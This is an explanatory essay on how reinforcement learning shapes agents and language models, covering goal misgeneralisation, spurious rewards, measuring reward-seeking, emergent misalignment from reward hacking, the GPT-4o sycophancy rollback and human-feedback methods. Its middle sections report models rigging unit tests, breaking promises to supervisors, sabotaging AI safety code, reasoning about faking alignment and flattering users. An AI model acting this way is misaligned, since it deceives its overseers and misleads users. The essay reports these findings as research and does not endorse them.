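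If every update equaled its average, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the probability of the rare action, A, from 0.1% to 50% in about 1,000 updates, with about 900 of them needed to reach 1%. A real run also depends on chance. If B gives no reward, 999 in 1,000 attempts at first leave θ unchanged, and an agent whose run ends before it tries A learns nothing about the larger reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that a reward function evaluates only what the agent tries during exploration.

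The same arithmetic can make an agent favour one of two behaviours that earn the same reward. Suppose a coding agent uses one method in 60% of attempts, another in 20%, and fails in the other 20%. Both methods earn 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. If the agent has a separate preference for each option, the average push on an option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. The common method gets a push of 0.12 and the other only 0.04. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the agent uses the common method about 90% of the time and the other about 9%, even though both still earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect, in which training can exaggerate a habit the agent already had.

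### Too little learning or the wrong reward

In the 25-square world described earlier, Jueng's agents headed for a pit worth 5 because they had learned too little. From the starting square, heading for that pit has a value of about 4.0, while heading for the goal has a value of 6.38. The agents used Q-learning, which updates estimates of value instead of preferences, but they too could learn only from what they tried. When the pit was worth 20, they headed for it because the reward made that the optimal policy, with a value of 16.86.

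The two faults need different fixes. Better exploration would help the agent with the pit at 5, but it would only make the other agent reach the pit more reliably, so that agent needs a different reward. Jueng's algorithm found the best route with the original rewards even when every move in training was random, so its update rule doesn't prevent it from learning the task.

Jueng could tell the cases apart by computing the optimal policy, but nobody can compute it for a language model working on real software. When such a model cheats, its developers have to infer from indirect evidence whether cheating was the best policy under the reward or a habit that was rewarded early in training.

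### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what a reward does. In a policy-gradient update, the reward multiplies the gradient. It strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and it need not appear in that computation. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot with a pattern that amounts to "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". Rewards for tidying up would strengthen this pattern. But the pattern concerns trash, so a robot that runs on it has no particular reason to press a button that delivers reward directly, unless it has pressed the button before and the reward strengthened that habit too.

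Some algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy, under which the agent would press the button, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner argues that if convergence were guaranteed in practice, people's own learning would force them to become drug addicts. Someone who foresees that a drug would change what they want can decline to try it, so they never receive the reward that would strengthen the habit.

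Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, uses the same case to explain why an agent may plan to avoid something its reward function would score highly. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned value function, because the actual reward comes only after it has acted. A person who avoids an addictive drug does so because their learned values score it as bad, even though their reward function would score it as good. Some people also take disulfiram to keep themselves from drinking, which Byrnes compares to an agent editing its own reward function. That may be fine for the person, but it is a problem for a programmer who wrote the reward function to control the agent.

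Byrnes argues that further training usually brings an agent's learned values closer to the reward, including its errors, and that an agent whose values fit the reward too closely will exploit those errors. Stopping training earlier leaves the agent with cruder values, which may fail in new situations. On this view, whether an agent ends up pursuing reward depends on how long it has learned and from how wide a range of situations.

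In another reply, *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training may favour patterns of thought that apply widely, because more circumstances reinforce them. An agent that works out what its grader rewards and then does it can score well in almost any environment, whereas a habit of grabbing trash helps only where there is trash. This is compatible with Turner's claim that reward does not automatically become an agent's goal, but it gives a reason to expect that reward often will, at least in systems able to think about their own training. Experiments are needed to test that prediction.

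### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known early experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gave a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but was using them to pursue something other than the coin.

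Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes classes it as inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, by contrast, the reward function itself scores the wrong thing, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners. The coin reward was correct in every training level, but running right and reaching the coin earned the same return. No update could therefore favour one over the other, and the agent learned the simpler habit of running right. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a few per cent of training levels made the failure much rarer.

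CoinRun supports Turner's negative claim, since the reward did not become the agent's goal. It provides little evidence for or against the selection argument, because a small network that maps game images to button presses has no concept of a grader and so could not have learned to please one.

### Gains from random rewards

Language models have learned far more before reinforcement learning begins than game agents have, and *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that the reward could be almost irrelevant. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with several reward functions, most of them deliberately poor. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

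| What the reward was for | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

When the reward is random, every answer has the same average reward, so r_A − r_B is 0 and the formula above gives an average push of 0. Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that stops a probability from rising much more than 20% in one round. Without clipping, the gain disappeared. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a word with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never restricts that word. Clipping therefore biases random updates towards what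 the model already tends to do.

One such tendency in this model was to reason by writing computer code, even though nothing ran the code. The model did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. For Qwen, answers that used code were more likely to be correct. Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Later work suggested that the MATH-500 test had leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5 models, which could help explain the gain. Given the opening of a MATH-500 problem, these models could often complete the question word for word and then answer it, but Llama3.1-8B could not. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Critics also argued that some of the reported gain came from better formatting, because the untrained model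 had often found the answer but failed to present it as the scoring program required.

These experiments show that a rise in score after training is poor evidence that the reward caused the improvement, but they don't show that a meaningless reward can teach mathematics. The clipping result also fits Turner's view that reward is one of several influences on what an update strengthens, along with the model's initial tendencies and the details of the algorithm.

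### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two often occur together. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with four cases.

| | Unintended action with high reward | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what earns reward | Rigs the unit tests after concluding that this will score higher | Leaves the tests alone because a grader might notice |
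| Doesn't reason about reward | The racing boat circles its targets | Simply solves the task |

A model that doesn't tamper with the tests only because a grader might notice is hard to detect, since it behaves well as long as it expects someone to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for such models by changing what models believed about their graders.

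The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that gives higher scores for list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer longer loops. The other set reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then compared how often each copy used comprehensions when writing code. If the copy whose grader prefers comprehensions used them much more often than the other, that would indicate reward-seeking. Copies that followed the users would show the opposite difference, and copies that followed neither the grader nor the users would show no difference.

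The documents had to give the two parties conflicting wishes, because in early trials they described only one party and the models inferred the others' wishes from it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks where graders and users wanted different things, the version trained to please graders favoured the grader by 81 percentage points. The method also identified the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It was less successful with the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the unmodified model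 had already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, all taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to favour the grader grew during the run, whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Pairings without a grader changed comparatively little, although they should have shifted as well if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

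The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

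The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% does not mean that the documents about finishing the task made it less honest. The documents about honesty made it much more honest, but only when the grader wanted honesty. When OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't, the model did what the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

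Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to rewrite the unit tests in coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one behaviour.

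This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, and so evidence against reading Turner as saying it never does. How often it happens is much less clear. The o3 result comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training differs from o3's, or because the method failed to detect the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

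Reinforcement learning did make Olmo more likely to say that it may be in a test. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training, and the later version says so roughly twice as often. This doesn't show that the model tries to please whoever set the test, though it could hardly do that without noticing the test.

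Evidence from models' internal activity suggests that they sometimes take a grader into account without saying so, though the effects are often mild. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of this unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes a later Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which researchers suppressed such awareness directly. Reward fell, but the changes in behaviour were mainly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious rise in misconduct.

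### Why the reward can't tell the difference

Training normally corrects an unwanted tendency by giving low scores to the behavior it produces. But if the grader is accurate, a model whose goal is the grader's approval and a model whose goal is to do the task well produce the same answers and receive the same updates.

Byrnes traces the problem to the fact that nearly all reward functions in use are what he calls "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, and he argues that a capable enough agent will learn to avoid getting caught. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what goes on inside the agent. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for encountering things it finds novel, are an existing example, and Byrnes thinks human social instincts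 also work this way.

Byrnes expects every behaviourist reward function to lead eventually to scheming, in which an AI acts cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something much worse. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, because it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built and assumes that the grader keeps missing the same sort of misconduct and the agent keeps finding it. The classification is useful even without the prediction, because it shows which problems better grading of behaviour alone can't fix.

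The variety of training environments may matter more than the accuracy of the grader, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 0.1% of attempts in every environment, and doing so raises the reward by 1. Each attempt in any environment then strengthens this habit by about 0.001. Suppose the model also has a skill that works in only one environment, where it uses the skill half the time for the same benefit. Each attempt in that environment strengthens the skill by 0.25, but attempts elsewhere don't strengthen it at all. If training divides its attempts equally among 250 environments, the habit and the skill grow at the same rate. With more environments, the habit grows faster. A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to match the skill.

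*Physics of RL* studies this trade-off in a mathematical toy model and finds the same kind of relationship, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate no matter how rare it is at the start. A commenter on the paper points out the main condition: reward-seeking must transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the skills specific to each one. If what the model learns about one grader doesn't help with the next, reward-seeking loses its advantage. If the hypothesis holds for real training, developers have a problem, because the variety they normally add to fix the CoinRun failure would also favor reward-seeking.

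Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, uses measurements instead of the toy model. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in a trait's frequency into the contributions of different training pressures, and they tested it across reinforcement learning pipelines. This could make the dispute with Turner easier to resolve, because both sides can ask which pressures are present in a given training run.

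### When hacking spreads to other misconduct

Some of what a model learns from a flawed reward is unrelated to getting reward. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either invented documents or its prompt. They then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software treated as success.

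The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

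The researchers then changed the training prompt, and in one version told the model that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand their environments. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This remedy is called inoculation prompting.

The actions and rewards were nearly the same in both versions, so a theory based only on which actions earn reward can't explain the difference. Turner's account explains it better. If an update strengthens the computation behind an action, then cheating against instructions may strengthen a general willingness to break rules, while cheating with permission may strengthen something closer to doing as asked. This is an interpretation, because the experiment did not examine the computations. Reward-seeking alone is a poor explanation for the model's sabotage of the safety project, which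 earned it no reward, although a model could in principle sabotage such work to protect its future chances to cheat.

An outside replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used programming-contest problems with the same loopholes and found some of the same spread. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's private environments, but its size probably varies with the model and the set-up. Inoculation has limits. Højmark and colleagues cite *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), which found that common remedies of this kind could leave the misconduct in place but hidden until a particular context triggered it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some learned shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, sometimes while the model's ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved.

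Good behaviour can generalise in the same way. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits to a model's wider reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on dozens of separate tests, including tests of reward hacking and deception. It improved even when the added training covered a single subject and the tests covered others. It also became harder to steer towards harmful behaviour.

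## What happens when people add signals to a reward?

A chess program that receives a reward only for winning may play forty moves before it gets any feedback on the first. A person watching could say "good" or "bad" after every move. The simplest way to use that judgement is to turn it into a number and add it to the written reward:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β · H(s,a)

R is the environment's reward, H is the person's signal, such as 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that this kind of guidance can greatly shorten learning even when a reward already exists. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) treats the two signals as complementary. The environment's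 reward is flawless by definition but carries little information, whereas a person's signal is informative but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

The environment's reward is flawless only if the designer specified the right task. Some people add signals to help an agent learn the task that the reward defines, and others add them to correct a reward that defines the wrong task. A method that suits the first purpose can be useless for the second.

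Adding a signal to a reward can go wrong because of the signal's scale, timing, meaning or change over time. Scale is a problem because a nod or a button press has no inherent point value. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) tried four values for the word "right" in two small video games. The best value was 100 points in Pac-Man and 1 point in Frogger, although both games gave 500 points for success and took away 500 for failure.

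People react late, so their signals can be credited to the wrong action. If an agent acts five times a second and its trainer needs 0.6 seconds to respond, the praise arrives three actions late. In fast tasks, Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over a short window of recent steps.

A deeper problem is that a person's approval of an action usually already reflects where the action leads, so it resembles the action's value more than a reward for a single step. Adding up approvals therefore counts future consequences twice.

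People's feedback on the same step changes over time, whereas a written reward function always gives that step the same number. If a trainer stops praising a move because the agent has mastered it, the agent's total reward for doing it correctly falls.

### The approval loop

In the example of the near exit and the far goal, suppose the agent can also step backwards. A friendly trainer gives 3 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.9, an agent one step from the goal can finish, which gives 10 + 3 = 13, or it can step back and forth for ever, which gives

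0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0 + 0.9³ × 3 + … = 2.7/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 14.2

So the best policy is to walk almost to the goal and never reach it. If c is the approval for each step forward, looping earns more than reaching the goal when 0.9c/0.19 exceeds 10 + c, or when c is above about 2.68. It takes less approval to make an agent loop if it discounts less. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is only about 0.21.

By the shaping theorem, potential-based feedback would prevent this. If the four states of the walk have potentials of −8, −6, −4 and −2, and both endings have a potential of 0, the feedback adds 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 2 to the rewards for the steps forward and subtracts 1.6 from the reward for a step back from the last state. One step from the goal, finishing is then worth 12 and looping is worth 2, so the gap is 10, the same as without feedback.

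A sensible trainer might give that feedback for the walk, but hardly anyone would give the matching reward for the near exit. The exit leads straight from a potential of −8 to 0, so the trainer would have to reward it with 8, far more than any step of the walk. Without that bonus, the feedback favours the walk and is no longer neutral.

Potential-based feedback also can't correct a mistake in the reward, because it doesn't change which policy is best. The user who pressed a button to subtract 1 whenever the agent left early could change the best route only because that signal was not potential-based. Anyone who uses feedback to change the task therefore risks changing it in the wrong way.

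### How people taught a robot cook

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people give the kind of rewards that a learning algorithm is designed for. They asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them. It had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

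Participants could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send the robot a positive or negative message, on a scale from −1 to 1, but they could not tell it what to do. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it, though the algorithm, ordinary Q-learning, ignored this. All but one of the 18 participants taught the robot the task, but they didn't use the rewards as the algorithm assumed.

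Many people used rewards to guide the robot's next action. The instructions described the messages as feedback, which concerns what has already happened, yet eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. As a clear case of guidance, the researchers looked for people who rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the robot was facing the shelf, and 15 of the 18 did. The robot had done nothing with the empty bowl or tray that deserved a reward, so the reward could only mean "use this next". The algorithm, however, credited the reward to whatever had just happened. If the robot had just put the flour back on the shelf, a reward for the bowl reinforced putting the flour back.

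Rewards were also mostly positive, at 69.8% on average. Most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing badly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain this. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative messages because it didn't visibly react to them. In a task that ends, a positive average acts like the per-step bonus described earlier and makes it worthwhile to delay finishing.

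The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because they saw that their feedback was working. The researchers had expected them to tire and give fewer. Many participants also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. They were adjusting to the learner, but this type of algorithm benefits most from early rewards.

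A study with eighteen people and one game can't show how common each habit is. The finding about guidance is the strongest, because there is no other plausible explanation for rewarding an unused bowl. The preference for positive rewards seems to depend more on the setting, since a later study with virtual dogs did not find it.

### Praise as a message

That later study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), explains why people fall into the approval loop. It distinguishes two ways to use a reward such as a dog biscuit. A trainer who uses biscuits as reinforcement has to design incentives for a dog that tries to collect them. When the trainer uses them as communication, a biscuit means "that was correct", and the dog has to work out what the trainer wants. A trainer who gives a biscuit for every step towards the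 house communicates clearly, but a dog that only wants biscuits will walk back and forth to collect more.

The researchers used a grid of nine squares, with a path leading up one side and along the top to a house, and a garden on the other four squares. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs each make one of the 24 possible moves, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing at least one loop of moves that would give a dog a net reward each time it went around.

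This result doesn't depend on how the researchers converted shocks and treats into numbers. When a loop included punishments, they asked each participant whether the dog would prefer a sequence such as two scoldings and three praises to nothing. They counted the loop only if the participant's own answers implied that the dog would enjoy it.

The participants had two main styles. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, including moves in the wrong direction, so the loop yields even more reward.

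A good trainer might praise each step at first and stop once the dog has learned it, which would remove the loop. In a second set of experiments, a dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the participant did. People reduced their praise for the intermediate steps, but slowly. After seven in-game days of perfect performance by the dog, feedback for these steps still averaged 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. By then, the longest loop through the garden no longer clearly gave a positive total reward, though shorter ones may have.

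In the last set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some programs maximised the total feedback, and others treated each response as evidence about which action the trainer thought correct. Both types learned to stay on the path. The programs that treated feedback as evidence usually also learned to enter the house, but those that maximised feedback tended to stay outside and collect praise. Participants did not reduce their praise when this happened. The outcome was the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

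The task was teachable, since in simulations a trainer who punished wrong moves moderately and gave a large reward only at the house succeeded with every program. But the better a program was at maximising reward, the harder people found it to teach. Programs that planned ahead using a map of the grid did worse on the whole task than programs that learned by habit, because they found the loop more reliably. Pan and colleagues observed the same pattern with written rewards, where more capable agents exploited flaws that weaker ones missed.

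Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards communication. Another explanation is that designing incentives over many steps is hard, as it was for the experts whom Booth and colleagues studied. The experiments can't fully separate the two. Either way, the designer of a system that adds up praise can't rely on its users to notice and remove the loop.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users also send such signals when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

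OpenAI trains such models with several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

Under the combined-reward formula, this can happen even when the primary signal has no faults. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the primary signal, but the flattering reply scores 2 points more on the signal from users. The candid reply gets the higher combined reward if the users' signal has a weight below 0.5. Above that weight, training pushes the model towards flattery.

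The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of user feedback that had trained the model. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small user trial, and the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during evaluation too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

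OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

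It is unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs feedback. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal. The case is still informative because the signal was only added to a reward that had worked acceptably, and a modest change in the balance was apparently enough to cause harm.

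### Feedback that guides choices without changing the reward

If the written reward is right and the agent only needs help learning, the designer can keep people's signals out of the reward. Knox and Stone built a model of a trainer's feedback from a training session, then tried eight ways of combining the model with the environment's reward. Their follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), compared the four that had been largely effective. A potential-based version was among the eight but not among these four, so feedback that is safe in theory may not help much.

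One of the four methods adds the predicted feedback to the reward, as in the combined formula. Action biasing adds it to the agent's value estimates only when the agent chooses an action, not when it learns from the result. Control sharing sometimes uses the model of the trainer to choose the action. The fourth method adds the feedback to the value estimates both when the agent chooses and when it learns.

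The difference matters in the approval loop. One step from the goal, under the environment's reward alone, finishing is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1, because the agent can still return and finish. Action biasing adds 3 to finishing, so the agent compares 13 with 8.1 and finishes. The agent doesn't include praise when it estimates what stepping back will lead to, so praise gives it no reason to loop.

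Knox and Stone tested the methods on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a moving cart. On both problems, action biasing and control sharing beat the environment's reward alone and the trainer's model alone, over the whole run and at its end. They also worked well with a wider range of weights. Adding feedback to the reward did worst overall, and in the pole task it made no significant difference even at its best weight. The evidence comes from only three trained models of feedback, one trained by an author, but the ranking was consistent.

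The researchers also reduced the feedback's influence over time, by 2% after each episode in the 2010 experiments, so that the environment's reward would determine the final policy. In the example, approval of 3 per step would fall below the threshold of 2.68 after six episodes. But if the weight falls only between episodes, an agent that loops forever never finishes the episode and the weight never falls, so episodes also need a time limit.

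Griffith and colleagues go a step further and don't treat feedback as a quantity at all. Their method, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a person's label is correct, and Δ the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action. The probability that the action is right is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C is 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. A hundred more would only bring the probability closer to 100%, so the agent gains nothing by earning the same praise again. If C is 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the probability stays at 50%.

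Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own estimates from experience. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that walking is best and a 70% chance that exiting is, and one "right" for walking gives 80% and 20%. The products are 0.24 and 0.14. After rescaling them to sum to 1, the agent walks with a probability of 63%.

The table compares the methods in Pac-Man and Frogger. A score of 0 means the feedback made no difference, and higher scores mean more reward during learning.

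| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, feedback on half of steps, 80% correct | Frogger, feedback on half of steps, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Advise did best in three of these four cases. It did not do noticeably worse than an agent without feedback in any of the eight conditions tested, while an agent with feedback added to its reward scored as low as −0.47.

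These results somewhat overstate how well Advise would work with human feedback, because a program supplied the feedback and Advise knew exactly how reliable it was. The program also labelled actions as correct or incorrect, as the method assumes. Someone who rewards any step onto the path, or rewards a bowl to suggest using it, means something else, and Advise would misinterpret it. The experiments with virtual dogs are reassuring, since people managed to teach programs that interpreted feedback in a similar way.

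### Repairing a wrong reward

Feedback that fades doesn't help when the written reward is wrong. If the code gives 8 for the near exit, an agent whose trainer's feedback keeps it on the walk will return to the exit once the feedback fades, so the correction has to become part of the reward.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, a method that automates the cycle in which designers watch an agent, notice a fault and edit the reward. The agent trains for a while, and the system shows the user its highest-scoring episodes. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong with it, for instance by pointing to a feature or stating a rule. The system generates 10,000 variants of that stretch that keep the important part and randomise the rest, and trains a neural network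 to recognise them. The network's output, multiplied by a weight λ, becomes a penalty in the next round. If the user marks the same fault again, the penalty grows.

The penalty covers several steps at a time, so it can discourage behavior that no score for a single step could capture, such as changing lanes too often.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the user marked | Best λ | Average number of marked stretches |
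|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Moving costs 1 but turning is free, so the agent turns for ever | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway | No penalty for changing lanes | More than two changes in five steps | 2 | 123 |
| Shop stock | No cost for deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4 |

With the best weight, the agents ended up close to agents trained on the true reward, though on the highway the researchers could show this clearly only for the number of lane changes. Scale remained a problem, because the best weights differed by a factor of 20 and the researchers found them by trial and error. In the grid, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 slowed learning, probably because the penalty began to discourage good actions too. The user was again a program, which applied the same rule every time and caught every fault it was shown.

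Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask the user only to compare. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction g for each step:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s,a,s′)

In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and the user compares its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. The system models the probability that the user prefers one episode to another as 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the first episode's return minus the second's, and adjusts g to fit the user's answers. In the running example, the exit is worth 8 and the walk 7.29, so the written reward gives a 33% chance that the user prefers the walk. If the user does prefer it, lowering the exit's reward to 5 fits that answer better, because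 it raises the predicted chance to 91%.

Raising the goal's reward would fit the answer equally well. The method is biased toward lowering the rejected episode's reward, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high somewhere. It also discourages changes where the written reward already ranked two episodes correctly. Both biases weaken over time, so the method can still correct a written reward that was too low.

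The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues, and on the tomato-watering robot task. It matched or beat every alternative on all four, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for straying from a base policy. After two rounds it was already ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from comparisons alone. It also ended up outperforming the reference policy on every task.

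These are the best results so far for repairing a badly wrong reward, but they depend on a simulated user that compared whole episodes using the true reward. An episode in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps, and a real person would probably miss much of what mattered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that the user's comparisons contain no errors.

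The repair doesn't always last, either. When new agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards, their performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task.

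## What happens when a reward is inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what a person does to a reward that would explain it, in three steps:

1. Record what the person does in each state, which gives an estimate of their policy.
2. Assume a rule by which people turn a reward into behaviour, called a behavioural model.
3. Search for reward functions that would produce the recorded behaviour under that rule.

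An engineer can then train an agent on the inferred reward, including in situations the person never encountered. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using the method to imitate a person and using it to learn what the person values. Only the second use requires the inferred reward to match the person's real aims, which is much harder to achieve than a good imitation.

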